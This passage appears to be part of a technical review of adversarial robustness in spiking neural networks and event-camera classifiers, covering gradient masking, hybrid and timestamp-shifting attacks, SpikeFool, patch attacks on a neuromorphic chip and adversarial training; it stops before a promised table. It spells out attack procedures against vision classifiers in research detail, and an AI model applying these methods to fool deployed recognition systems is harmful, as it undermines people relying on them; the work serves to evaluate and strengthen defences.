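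## The claim that spiking networks resist attack by nature

Some researchers have argued that a spiking network needs less protection than an ordinary one because its neurons already dampen small changes to their input. If so, an undefended spiking network would keep a good share of its accuracy under attack, and adversarial training would help less. This resistance might come from all-or-nothing spikes, the leak of membrane potential, random coding of the input, and sparse gradients.

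### How spiking could blunt an attack

As in the earlier example, a spiking neuron's steady input can rise a little without changing its spike timing, because the threshold absorbs the change. A unit in an ordinary network would pass on part of that rise, and later layers could amplify it. But if the spiking neuron's input starts just below a switching point, the same rise makes it spike more often. A large network will usually have some neurons this close to switching. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue on theoretical grounds that neurons near their threshold are the key limit on the robustness of directly trained spiking networks.

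The leak makes a disturbance fade. If the potential halves at each step, a one-off disturbance of 0.08 shrinks to 0.01 after three steps, provided the neuron doesn't spike. Geng and Li (2023), in *HoSNNs*, credit Chowdhury and colleagues with showing earlier that leaky neurons filter noise. An attacker who repeats the disturbance at every step avoids much of this fading, since the potential then builds up toward 0.16 above its normal value.

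Random coding, which researchers call Poisson coding, turns a photograph into spikes by making each input neuron spike at each time step with a probability equal to the brightness of its pixel. Suppose an attacker brightens a mid-grey pixel by 8/255, a common budget for photographs. Over 70 steps this adds about 2.2 spikes to an expected 35, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 4.2, which hides the change to a single pixel. Across 100 pixels that all push a neuron in the same direction, however, the attack adds about 220 spikes, while the noise is only about 42. Event recordings lack even this limited protection because they already consist of spikes and need no random coding.

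The argument from sparse gradients is more mathematical. Luu (2025), in *Accuracy-Robustness Trade Off via Spiking Neural Network Gradient Sparsity Trail*, uses a bound by Liu and colleagues, which compares a network's vulnerability to an attack, $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, with its vulnerability to random noise of the same maximum size, $\rho_{\text{rand}}$:

$$3 \le \frac{\rho_{\text{adv}}}{\rho_{\text{rand}}} \le 3\,\|\nabla_x f_y(x)\|_0.$$

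The right-hand side counts the input values whose gradient is not zero. The bound follows from treating the network as roughly linear near the input, with gradient $g$. The best L-infinity attack then moves every value by $\varepsilon$ and changes the class score by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Uniform random noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ causes a mean squared change of $\varepsilon^2\|g\|_2^2/3$. The attack's squared change divided by the noise's mean squared change is $3\|g\|_1^2/\|g\|_2^2$. This ratio equals 3 if one input value has all the gradient, and $3n$ if $n$ values share it equally. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the bound is 9,216, but it drops to 300 if only 100 values have a nonzero gradient.

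Luu concludes that vulnerability rises with the number of non-zero entries. The bound doesn't quite establish that, because a lower upper bound doesn't necessarily mean lower vulnerability. A more basic problem is that the bound uses the surrogate gradient, and a zero there doesn't guarantee that changing the input value will leave every spike unchanged.

### The 2019 comparison

*A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Panda and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary network with two spiking ones on CIFAR-10, all with the same nine-layer design, VGG-9. One spiking network was converted from an ordinary network and used non-leaky neurons and 2,000 time steps per image. The team trained the other directly with spikes, using leaky neurons and 70 time steps.

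They attacked the networks with FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, and iterative versions with two to seven steps. Because computing gradients through the spikes was awkward, they copied each spiking network's weights into an ordinary network and computed the attack there. The table shows the white-box FGSM results with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Loss in percentage points | Accuracy under attack |
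|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 27.8 | 61.7% |
| Spiking, converted | 85.6% | 43.5 | 42.1% |
| Spiking, trained with spikes | 87.1% | 35.5 | 51.6% |

The spiking networks did worse under this attack and under the other white-box attacks, except for a targeted iterative one. The attacks on them were probably weaker than they could have been, because they relied on an ordinary network with copied weights, which only approximates the dynamics of spikes.

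The evidence for natural resistance came from black-box attacks. Sharmin and colleagues computed altered images on a separately trained network, then gave the same images to two spiking networks and an ordinary one. The spiking networks lost less accuracy, which the team tentatively attributed to randomness in the spike trains.

Poor transfer between the two kinds of network may be a better explanation. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between spiking and non-spiking models, so an attacker who works on an ordinary substitute is at a disadvantage against a spiking target. The choice of substitute also mattered greatly in Sharmin and colleagues' own results. As they raised the budget of a targeted attack from 8/255 to 64/255, the spike-trained network's loss rose from 6 to 22 points on examples from an ordinary network,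 and from 6 to 50 on examples computed from another spiking network's weights.

Transfer doesn't explain the whole difference, because the spiking targets also lost less accuracy than the ordinary one when the examples came from a spiking network's weights. But the team had computed those examples on an ordinary copy too, so the source was more like the ordinary target than the label "spiking" suggests.

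With a budget of 16/255, the converted network lost more accuracy than the other spiking network under most white-box attacks and under attacks computed from another converted network. When the attacks were computed from an ordinary network, the two losses were within a point of each other. Sharmin and colleagues suggested that conversion preserves less of the helpful randomness, and the numbers of time steps fit this idea. For a mid-grey pixel under Poisson coding, the random error in its average brightness is about 0.06 after 70 steps but only 0.011 after 2,000. The attack, at about 0.063, is therefore almost six times as large as the noise in the converted network but only about as large as the noise in the other. But the networks differed in leak as well as in training method, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either.

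### Sparse gradients without a defence

Luu's experiments seem at first to make a stronger case. Luu trained spiking residual networks of 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial examples, then attacked them with FGSM and seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The neurons had no leak and the input coding was deterministic, so neither leak nor random coding can account for the results.

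The table shows a comparison with SNN-RAT, a form of adversarial training for spiking networks. SEW-ResNet and Spiking-ResNet are designs for residual networks, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SNN-RAT, WRN-16 | 92.69% | 50.78% | 22.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended SEW-ResNet50, max pooling | 73.34% | 51.09% | 40.55% |
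| CIFAR-10 | Undefended SEW-ResNet50, average pooling | 75.28% | 49.88% | 33.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNN-RAT, WRN-16 | 69.32% | 28.08% | 11.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended SEW-ResNet50, max pooling | 38.91% | 21.27% | 16.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended SEW-ResNet50, average pooling | 43.40% | 22.02% | 13.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended Spiking-ResNet50 | 20.56% | 3.32% | 2.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended VGG-11 | 73.33% | 5.30% | 0.02% |

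On both datasets, an undefended network is more accurate under PGD than an adversarially trained one, but much less accurate on clean inputs. Spiking alone can't explain its robustness to PGD, because VGG-11 also spikes and PGD reduces its accuracy to almost zero.

Luu traces the difference to zeros in the gradient. In the 18-layer SEW-ResNet, the share of zeros was 29.01% at the spiking neurons and 37.88% at the max-pooling layer. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so the other values get a gradient of zero in the backward pass. Average pooling spreads the gradient over the whole region. Switching to it removed the zeros in that layer and reduced the share at some spiking layers to 16.52%.

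The change made PGD more effective on all three SEW-ResNets and both datasets, by 2.66 to 8.61 points. The results for FGSM were less consistent, and on CIFAR-100 the two deeper networks became slightly more accurate under it. Clean accuracy rose by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.13 to 4.49 points on CIFAR-100. Luu attributes this gain to the fact that the gradients for the input and for the early weights share most of the same chain of derivatives, so zeros in that chain obstruct learning as well as the attacker. This can explain only a small part of the accuracy loss, however, since the 50-layer network with average pooling is still more than 17 points behind SNN-RAT on clean CIFAR-10 images.

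It is unclear whether the zeros made the network harder to fool or only made PGD less effective. Luu suspected that obfuscated gradients had affected the benchmark, and checked that the size of the gradient could still be computed. That rules out missing or undefined gradients, but a well-defined gradient can still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. A more informative test would keep max pooling in the forward pass and use the gradient of average pooling in the backward pass. If PGD then did much better against the same trained network, the zeros had been obstructing the search. Retraining with average pooling can't settle the question, because it changes the network as well as the attack.

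### Networks trained by local learning rules

Work on local learning does separate the network from the search. Backpropagation sends errors down through the network using the same weights that carried the signals up. Brains probably don't do this, and it is costly on a chip that learns as it runs, so researchers have looked for rules that need less communication between layers. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested three of them:

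- Feedback alignment sends errors down layer by layer, but through fixed random matrices instead of the network's weights.
- Direct feedback alignment sends the error at the output straight to every layer, again through random matrices.
- Local error learning gives each layer its own loss, computed from a random readout of that layer's activity.

The experiments used versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 74.50% with backpropagation, 71.16% with feedback alignment, 68.20% with direct feedback alignment and 63.20% with local errors. Under an ordinary FGSM attack, the networks trained by the three local rules appeared more robust than the one trained by backpropagation.

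The attack had used the same random matrices as the training. Leaving out time, the correct gradient for the input of a network with $N$ layers is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = W_1^{\mathsf T} D_1\, W_2^{\mathsf T} D_2 \cdots W_N^{\mathsf T} D_N\, e,$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights of layer $i$, $D_i$ the surrogate derivatives of its neurons, and $e$ the error at the output. Feedback alignment replaces the weights in this product with random matrices $G_i$. Training can cope, because the real weights gradually adapt to the random signals. The attacker needs to know what the finished network will do with a changed pixel, and the random matrices are a poor guide to that.

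FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so wrong signs weaken it. Suppose an output depends on two inputs with weights 2 and −1. Moving each input by 0.1 in the right direction raises the output by 0.3. If a random matrix gives the second input's gradient the wrong sign, the two changes partly cancel and the output rises by only 0.1. With thousands of inputs and signs no better than chance, the changes cancel nearly completely. Lin and Sengupta found that FGSM weakened as they put random matrices into more layers of the backward pass, but using more than four layers weakened it no further.

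Their remedy, which they call a hybrid attack, takes three steps:

1. Build a second spiking network with the same structure as the target, but with ordinary backpropagation in its backward pass.
2. Copy the target's trained weights into it.
3. Compute the attack on the copy with surrogate gradients, then give the altered images to the target.

The hybrid was the strongest attack Lin and Sengupta compared on both datasets. It also beat the original attacks in tests with PGD, with a substitute network the attacker had to train, and with non-spiking networks. They plot the losses in accuracy without stating the values in the text. They also measure each loss relative to clean accuracy, so equal losses don't mean equal robustness. If an attack halved both accuracies on CIFAR-10, the network trained by backpropagation would be left with 37.25% accuracy and the one trained with local errors with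 31.6%.

The hybrid's copy and its target have the same structure, neuron settings and weights, so they give the same answer to every input and differ only in their backward passes. An image that fools the copy therefore also fools the target. Lin and Sengupta understate this when they describe the hybrid as relying on transfer between models. The network was vulnerable to these images before anyone had a good way to find them.

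*Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, supports the same conclusion. It compared local learning rules with backpropagation on N-MNIST and a speech dataset. Local learning had an advantage under FGSM, but not under a backdoor attack, which poisons the training data and needs no gradients. This is weaker evidence than the hybrid attack, because resisting poisoned training data differs from resisting altered inputs.

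### Harder to fool, or harder to search

For an input $x$ with label $y$, the smallest change that fools the network has size

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}.$$

The smallest change to an input $x$ that fools the network has size $r(x)$, so a larger $r(x)$ means the network is harder to fool. A successful attack proves that $r(x)$ is no larger than the change it made, but a failed attack gives no bound on $r(x)$.

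Most of the evidence concerns the attacker's search for adversarial inputs. The hybrid attack is the clearest example because it does more damage to the same network. Xu and colleagues tested 19 models on three sets of photographs and found that the success of white-box attacks on spiking networks depends heavily on the attacker's choice of surrogate gradient. Changing the surrogate in an attack doesn't alter the trained network, so this result also concerns the search. Wang and colleagues say such tests are unreliable because gradients vanish as they pass through the spikes.

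There is less evidence that spiking networks are harder to fool. Sharmin and colleagues' black-box results offer some support, because vanishing gradients in the target can't weaken an attack computed on another network. Lin and Sengupta also found that their hybrid FGSM did less damage to spiking networks than to ordinary ones, and suggested that converting continuous values to spikes reduces the effect of small changes. But they had to use surrogate gradients to attack the spiking networks, while the ordinary ones gave them exact gradients, so some of the gap may come from a weaker search. Spiking networks may still have a modest natural advantage, but these experiments can't measure it.

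Geng and Li tried to make the neuron itself resistant. Their method records each neuron's average potential over time on clean training data. When an input later pushes the potential away from this average, feedback counters the deviation by adjusting the neuron's threshold. They trained these networks on weak FGSM examples with a budget of 2/255, then tested them with seven-step PGD at 8/255. The networks reached 43.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16.66% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.54% and 0.04% for a conventional spiking network. The training included adversarial examples, so these gains aren't evidence of natural resistance. Geng and Li argue that gradient masking can't explain the gains because the method adds no randomness, but other deterministic defences have masked gradients.

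### What counts as the undefended baseline

The conventional networks in Geng and Li's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests and the VGG-11 in Luu's table all fall below 1% accuracy under PGD. An undefended SEW-ResNet50 keeps 40.55% on CIFAR-10 at the same attack budget. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether adversarial training appears to help. On CIFAR-100, SNN-RAT raises VGG-11's accuracy under PGD from 0.02% to 10.38% and lowers its clean accuracy by 2.44 points. If the baseline is instead the undefended SEW-ResNet50, which keeps 16.03% under PGD, the same training appears to reduce robustness by more than five points.

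A fair baseline is an undefended network with the same architecture, input coding and number of time steps as the adversarially trained one, tested with an attack strong enough for both. If the undefended network keeps much of its accuracy, the tester should try other surrogate gradients, more attack steps and a gradient-free attack before attributing the robustness to spiking. A weak attack may make the benefit of adversarial training look too small by overstating the baseline's robustness, or too large by overstating the trained network's robustness more. Poor gradients can also weaken the search for adversarial examples during adversarial training.

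## An object classifier trained on shifted and added events

An ordinary convolutional network has no spikes, so an attacker can compute its gradients exactly. If such a network also fails on slightly altered event recordings, spiking neurons can't be the only cause. Lee and Myung (2022), in *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, attacked such a network by shifting events in time and adding new ones, then trained it on the altered recordings. Training raised its accuracy under time shifts from 2.99% to 52.79%, although the time-shift attack ran for only three steps.

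### Timestamps as network input

The network's input is an event spike tensor, a format that Gehrig, Loquercio and colleagues (2019) introduced in *End-to-End Learning of Representations for Asynchronous Event-Based Data*. Like an event grid, the tensor has a cell for every pixel, polarity and time bin. But each event adds its timestamp to the cell instead of a count of one, and it can contribute to more than one bin. With times scaled to run from 0 to 1, the value for one pixel and polarity at bin time $t_n$ is

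$$S[t_n] = \sum_k t_k\,w(t_n - t_k),$$

where $t_k$ are the times of the events at that pixel and $w$ is a kernel, a function that sets how much an event counts towards each bin. A simple kernel is the triangle $w(d) = \max(0,\,1-|d|/\Delta t)$, with $\Delta t$ the spacing of the bins. If the bins are 0.2 apart, an event at time 0.50 adds 0.25 to the bin at 0.4 and 0.25 to the bin at 0.6. Moving the event to 0.56 changes these amounts to 0.112 and 0.448. The input therefore varies smoothly with the timestamp, which gives the attacker a usable gradient for every event.

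Gehrig and colleagues used a small network to learn the kernel and passed the tensor to ResNet-34, a standard image classifier pretrained on photographs. With nine bins, this design correctly classified 81.7% of N-Caltech101 test recordings. Lee and Myung used the same design with ten, five or one bins, training on 4,356 recordings from 100 classes and testing on another 2,612.

According to *Making Every Event Count* (2025), timing has little to do with the class because the camera movement is always the same, as with N-MNIST. Gehrig and colleagues still reached 71.3% accuracy after discarding the timestamps and keeping only event counts for each pixel and polarity.

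### Shifting events in time

The first part of the attack leaves every event at its pixel and changes only its timestamp. It is PGD with a step and a budget that depend on the number of bins $B$:

$$t^{(i+1)} = \Pi\!\left(t^{(i)} + \frac{\alpha}{B f}\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_t \mathcal{L}\right).$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps each event within $\varepsilon/(Bf)$ of its original time, and $f$ is the relative frequency of the camera's movement. The default budget is one bin width, and the step is half of that. With ten bins, the budget is 0.10 of the recording and the step is 0.05, and with five bins they are 0.20 and 0.10. Lee and Myung capped the step to keep the changes hard to see, so they also used 0.20 and 0.10 for the one-bin model.

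These shifts are large for a sensor with microsecond timestamps, since 0.20 of a recording is roughly 60 milliseconds, more than half of one camera movement. The budget limits how far each event moves but not how many move, so the attack can shift all of them.

Shifting events alone fooled the undefended models on 95.50% of recordings with ten bins, 96.13% with five and 95.96% with one. Non-spiking networks may be easier targets than spiking ones. A later timing-only attack on N-Caltech101, described in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, 2026), fooled two non-spiking networks on 89% and 71% of recordings and two spiking networks on 44% and 36%, though surrogate gradients may have weakened the attack on the spiking ones.

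Lee and Myung also varied the budget, keeping the step at half of it. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against undefended models, with budgets given as fractions of the recording.

| Model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bins | 95.11% | 95.50% | 93.40% | 94.96% | 90.66% |
| Ten bins, polarities merged | 94.89% | 95.14% | 93.18% | 89.86% | 87.99% |
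| Five bins | 90.56% | 94.74% | 95.49% | 96.13% | 94.83% |
| One bin | 62.61% | 86.01% | 93.63% | 95.96% | 98.05% |

With several bins, a larger budget eventually made the attack less successful. Lee and Myung attribute this to the camera's repeated movement, which means a long shift can carry an event into another bin that already holds similar information. They tested this by keeping only the first half of each recording and stretching it to full length, which halves the frequency of the movement. The attack's best budget against the ten-bin model then rose from 0.10 to 0.20.

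That explains why a long shift can be harmless, but a budget of 0.25 also permits every shift that a budget of 0.10 does. The falling success rate is therefore one of the signs of a weak search that Athalye and colleagues list. With merged polarities, at least 95.14% of the recordings had an adversarial version within 0.10, but the attack with a budget of 0.25 succeeded on only 87.99%.

The step size is a likely reason. When each step is half the budget, three steps leave an event either half the budget or the full budget from where it started, unless it reaches the end of the recording. At a budget of 0.25, every other shift is at least 0.125, which is longer than a whole bin in the ten-bin model, so the attack can't use a shorter shift even if one would do more damage.

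### Null events

A pixel that recorded nothing has no timestamp, and so no gradient. Lee and Myung put a placeholder there, which they call a null event, with a timestamp of 0. Real events have times above 0 and empty cells of the tensor hold 0, so a null event changes neither the input nor the network's output. But the attacker can compute how the loss would change if the null event's timestamp increased.

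The attack turns some null events into real ones:

1. Place five null events at every combination of pixel and polarity that has no event.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to their timestamps and keep the 1% with the largest positive values.
3. Give each of these a random time between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the times with ten PGD steps of 0.01, staying within 0.1 of the random start.
5. Separate any events that coincide at the same pixel by the sensor's smallest time step.

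A sensor area of 240 by 180 pixels has 86,400 combinations of pixel and polarity, so the attack adds at most 4,320 events, less than 4% of an average recording. It outputs a list of events that could be fed to the classifier in place of the original. Lee and Myung contrast this with earlier attacks by Marchisio and colleagues, which altered a grid. There is no general way to recover an event list from an altered tensor once a nonlinear kernel has combined the events.

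Added events were much less effective than shifts. On their own they fooled the ten-bin model on 14.65% of recordings, the five-bin model on 24.59% and the one-bin model on 61.47%. The way the attack chooses locations may partly explain this. A null event contributes $t\,w(t_n-t)$ to the bin at $t_n$, and the derivative at $t=0$ is $w(t_n)$. With the triangular kernel, this is zero for every bin except the first. The gradient therefore identifies pixels where a very early event would raise the loss, but the attack then gives the event a random time. A learned kernel can be wider, which would reduce the mismatch, and a one-bin model has no later bin for the event to fall into.

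Shifting and adding events together fooled the five-bin model on every recording it had classified correctly. Across seven combinations of tensor and kernel, the attack's success rate averaged 97.95%. The average was about 71% when the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class.

### Why attacks on ten bins fail on one

Lee and Myung also gave recordings altered for one model to another. The table shows how often they fooled the second model.

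| Model attacked | Computed on ten bins | Computed on ten bins, polarities merged | Computed on one bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bins | – | 27.51% | 27.51% |
| Ten bins, polarities merged | 27.47% | – | 46.85% |
| One bin | 0.72% | 0.86% | – |

Attacks computed on ten bins hardly affect the one-bin model because the shifts can cancel out when all the events are summed in one bin. Suppose a pixel has two events, at times 0.42 and 0.68, and the attack moves them to 0.52 and 0.58. With ten bins, both events move from separate bins into a third that was empty, so three cells change. With a single bin that adds up the timestamps, the total stays at 1.10. An attack computed on the one-bin model has to change such totals, and those changes remain when the recording is divided into ten bins.

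The one-bin model is still vulnerable to shifts computed directly on it. With a budget of 0.10, the same as for the ten-bin attack, these fooled it on 86.01% of recordings. Harmful shifts of that size are common, but an attacker working with ten bins has no reason to find them. Merging the bins also removes only some of the timing information when the tensor holds timestamps. If it held counts, moving an event within a bin would not change the tensor. Dipu and colleagues use this property to hide attacks from coarser models.

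### The adversarially trained network

After 30 epochs of ordinary training, Lee and Myung adversarially trained the five-bin model for five more epochs on both original and attacked recordings. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the initial rate in ordinary training. The table adds success rates calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, shifted | ASR, shifted | Accuracy, shifted and added | ASR, shifted and added |
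|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.99% | 2.99% | 96.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 80.67% | 52.79% | 34.6% | 22.86% | 71.7% |

Accuracy against shifts rises by almost 50 points, about 1,300 of the 2,612 test recordings, while clean accuracy falls by 4.32 points, about 113 recordings. Sampling error is only about one point, so it can't explain either change.

The trained network does much worse against the combined attack. Adding a few thousand events makes it misclassify more than half of the recordings it still classified correctly after the shifts. Lee and Myung do not say whether the training recordings contained added events as well as shifted ones. If they contained only shifts, the network's robustness carried over poorly to a kind of change it hadn't been trained on. If they contained both, five epochs of training weren't enough for it to learn to resist the combination.

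A simpler defence, ignoring timestamps, might do better against shifts alone. Gehrig and colleagues' classifier only counts events, so no shift could lower its 71.3% accuracy, compared with 52.79% for the adversarially trained network. The comparison is rough because the two teams split the data differently. Added events could still fool the count-only classifier, and it would be a poor choice for gestures that differ mainly in the order of events.

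### What a longer or different attack could change

The test used the same family of attack as the training, and if the settings were also the same, the search over timestamps was short in both. With five bins and the default step, nearly every shifted event moves by about 30 or 60 milliseconds. The network may have learned to tolerate shifts of roughly those sizes but not shifts of 10 or 45 milliseconds, which the budget also permits. An attack with more, smaller steps would test this.

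In image classification, *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports an adversarially trained network with 76.31% accuracy under one step of PGD and 43.65% under 20. The network showed none of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, and its accuracy fell to 10.70%, 0.49% and zero as the budget doubled three times. So an adversarially trained network can lose over 30 points to an attack with more steps even when its gradients work properly. Accuracy would probably fall less between three steps and 20 than between one and 20. On event data, Dipu and colleagues likewise found that extra PGD steps raised the success rate of their timing attack.

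The network's accuracy under these budgets is therefore at most 52.79% and 22.86%. A stronger attack would also shrink the measured benefit of training, because the undefended network's accuracy under shifts can fall by at most 2.99 more points. Lee and Myung varied the budget only for undefended models, and those results already suggested a weak search. Varying it for the trained network, with more steps and several random starts, would be straightforward because the gradients are exact.

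A different attack might need much smaller changes. *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moved existing events in both space and time, using 20 rounds of 100 steps and adjusting the penalty for large changes from round to round. On every N-Caltech101 recording, the attack fooled three undefended networks that take events as a list of points instead of a grid. The average time shift was at most 0.09% of the recording's length, or about 0.3 milliseconds, while Lee and Myung's shifts were typically at least a hundred times larger. The comparison is loose because the networks differ and because Ren and colleagues allow fractional pixel positions, which no event camera can report. They also didn't attack an adversarially trained network. But moving events between pixels is not among the changes that Lee and Myung describe for training,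 so there is no particular reason to expect the trained network to resist it.

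## A gesture recogniser trained on one attack and tested with another

Lee and Myung tested their network with the same kind of attack it was trained on. Büchel and colleagues trained spiking networks for DVS Gesture on one attack and tested them with another, SpikeFool, which is designed to fool the network by changing as few cells of a binary grid as possible. After training, SpikeFool needed about three times as many changes, but it still succeeded more than 95% of the time. Whether that is a good defence depends on how many changes the attacker can make.

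### How SpikeFool searches

Unlike PGD, SpikeFool has no preset limit on how much it can change the input. It adapts SparseFool, which attacks photographs and relies on an older attack called DeepFool.

1. Find the nearest decision boundary. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current input. It steps straight towards the boundary with the closest rival class, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the answer changes, because real boundaries are curved.
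2. Make the change sparse. DeepFool's step alters almost every cell slightly. A linear solver looks for a change that reaches the same boundary by altering a few cells a lot, while keeping every cell between 0 and 1.
3. Round every cell to a whole number of events.
4. Start again from the rounded grid if the network still answers correctly.

If $f_y$ is the score of the correct class, $f_k$ the score of the rival and $w$ the gradient of $f_k - f_y$, then DeepFool's step is

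$$\delta = \frac{f_y(x)-f_k(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Suppose the correct class leads by 0.7 and only four cells matter, all empty, with gradients of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. DeepFool would raise them by 0.97, 0.58, 0.19 and 0.19. The sparse solution fills the first cell, which closes 0.5 of the 0.7 gap, and raises the second by 0.67 to close the rest. Rounding turns 0.67 into 1, so the attack adds two events and leaves the other two cells empty.

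In a spiking network this search easily stalls. DeepFool's steps shrink as the input approaches the boundary, and a tiny step may not push any neuron over its threshold. The output spike counts then stay the same and the attack makes no progress. Büchel and colleagues therefore set a minimum size, $\eta$, for the change at every DeepFool iteration. This raised SpikeFool's success rate against their N-MNIST network from 12.9% of 100 recordings to above 99%. A tester who left out the minimum could have mistaken an undefended network for a very robust one.

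SpikeFool mostly adds events. On N-MNIST it added an average of 214 per recording and removed 7.6. It often put the added events in small patches in important parts of the picture, and near the start of the recording. The team's explanation for the timing is that the effect of an early spike doesn't fade in neurons without a leak, so it has longer to contribute to a later spike. The background activity filter would probably let through many of the events in a patch, though the team didn't test this.

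### The spike-compatible gradient attack

*Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes the strongest rival attack in the comparison. At each iteration, the attack converts the gradient into whole events. It scales the gradient's absolute values to between 0 and 1 and keeps each entry with a probability equal to its scaled value, which on N-MNIST discards more than 96% of the nonzero entries. It then adds an event where a remaining entry is positive and removes one where it is negative, ignoring impossible changes such as adding an event to a full cell. The attack stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, or after 25 iterations.

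Liang and colleagues used a surrogate that is constant near the threshold and zero elsewhere, so the attack sometimes has no gradient to convert. At the first iteration, the gradient was zero in every input cell for 130 of 500 N-MNIST recordings and 41 of 500 from CIFAR10-DVS. When this happens, the attack flips cells at random and tries again from the altered input. At the recommended rate of 5%, one round of flipping changes about 1,700 of the 34,680 cells in each of their N-MNIST grids.

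Büchel and colleagues avoided random flipping by choosing a different surrogate. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* that the surrogate used in training can be hidden from attackers, who may therefore have to choose a different one anyway.

The training loss also affected how easy the networks were to attack. Liang and colleagues ran targeted attacks, which try to force a particular wrong answer, on N-MNIST. These succeeded 99.44% of the time against a network trained with squared error and 16.78% against one trained with cross-entropy. They then raised the firing threshold of the second-to-last layer while computing the attack, and tested the altered recordings on the unchanged network. This raised the success rate of untargeted attacks to almost 100% on every dataset and also helped targeted ones, up to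 a point. The cross-entropy networks had therefore seemed resistant partly because the search missed attacks that would have worked, as it did with the networks trained by local learning rules.

Büchel and colleagues reimplemented this attack and compared it with SpikeFool on 1,000 inputs from each dataset. For DVS Gesture, the inputs were 200-millisecond slices divided into 20 bins. Lower values of the sparsity setting $\lambda$ give fewer changes.

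| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median changed cells | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool, η = 0.2, λ = 2 | 99.53% | 256 | 24.9 s |
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool, η = 0.5, λ = 2 | 99.88% | 272 | 12.0 s |
| N-MNIST | Liang and colleagues | 100% | 865 | 0.7 s |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, η = 0.1, λ = 3 | 100% | 311 | 2.6 s |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, η = 0.1, λ = 2 | 99.87% | 200 | 2.4 s |
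| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, η = 0.1, λ = 1 | 97.61% | 116 | 2.9 s |
| DVS Gesture | Liang and colleagues | 99.77% | 1,346 | 0.5 s |

Both attacks nearly always succeed, but they differ in how many changes they make. On gestures, SpikeFool changed about a seventh as many cells as the other attack, at almost the same success rate. It was slower, especially on N-MNIST.

### On a chip, and with a patch

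Büchel and colleagues used SpikeFool to compute attacks on 777 gesture slices in simulation, then ran them on Speck2b, a prototype chip from SynSense with 327,000 neurons. The attack fooled the chip on 88.05% of the slices and the simulation on 93.28%. The team suggests that the difference comes from the chip's eight-bit weights, events dropped because of its limited throughput, and detail lost in converting grids back into events.

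The chip experiment used bins of 2 milliseconds instead of 10, which made the search harder and may explain why even the simulated success rate was below 99%. The successful attacks added a median of 903 events, an increase of 9.3%. Nobody optimised the attack against the chip itself, so 88% probably understates its vulnerability.

An attack like this isn't practical against a live camera, because the attacker would have to know the recording in advance and insert events with millisecond precision. The team therefore also tried a patch, a block of events computed once from training data that pushes the classification of any recording towards a chosen gesture. An attacker might produce something similar with a flickering light in front of the camera. When the patch was placed at random within the gesture's area, its success rate in simulation ranged from 49.7% to 99.0% across the eleven target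 gestures and averaged 77%. On the chip, the average was about 68%.

Patches of random events succeeded only 19% of the time on average, but 80.7% of the time when the target was "right hand wave" and 77.0% when it was "left hand wave". The computed patch for "arm roll" succeeded 63.6% of the time in simulation but 5.0% on the chip, which couldn't process the burst of events at the start of the patch. A patch placed far from its intended position usually produced the gesture that normally occurs at the new position, so the network had evidently learned where gestures happen as much as how they move.

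### Training with TRADES

Büchel and colleagues defended gesture networks by training them with TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked inputs. They generated the attacked inputs with five steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 0.5, choosing PGD because it can attack many recordings at once.

On a binary grid, a budget below 1 would normally rule out every flip. The team avoided this by keeping a continuous copy of the recording alongside the binary one. The network receives the rounded grid, but the gradient updates the copy. Small steps can therefore add up until a cell rounds to 1, whereas without the copy a cell that moved from 0 to 0.1 would return to 0 at every iteration. A budget of 0.5 is exactly at the rounding point, so a cell can flip only if it reaches the edge of the permitted range, and even then the result depends on how the software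 rounds 0.5.

The training attack can change all 655,360 cells of a slice, but each only slightly, while SpikeFool flips a few cells completely. The training attack was also fairly weak. In a separate comparison on undefended networks, this kind of PGD succeeded on 88.30% of gesture slices and 48.63% of N-MNIST recordings, even with a final stage that the team left out of training to save time. A probabilistic version, which treats each cell as a random draw and averages gradients over ten draws, reached 99.22% and 100%, but it would have made training much slower.

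The table shows how the networks did against SpikeFool as the weight $\beta$ on the penalty increased. Robust accuracy can be calculated from the other two percentages, and here it is measured with no limit on the number of changes SpikeFool can make.

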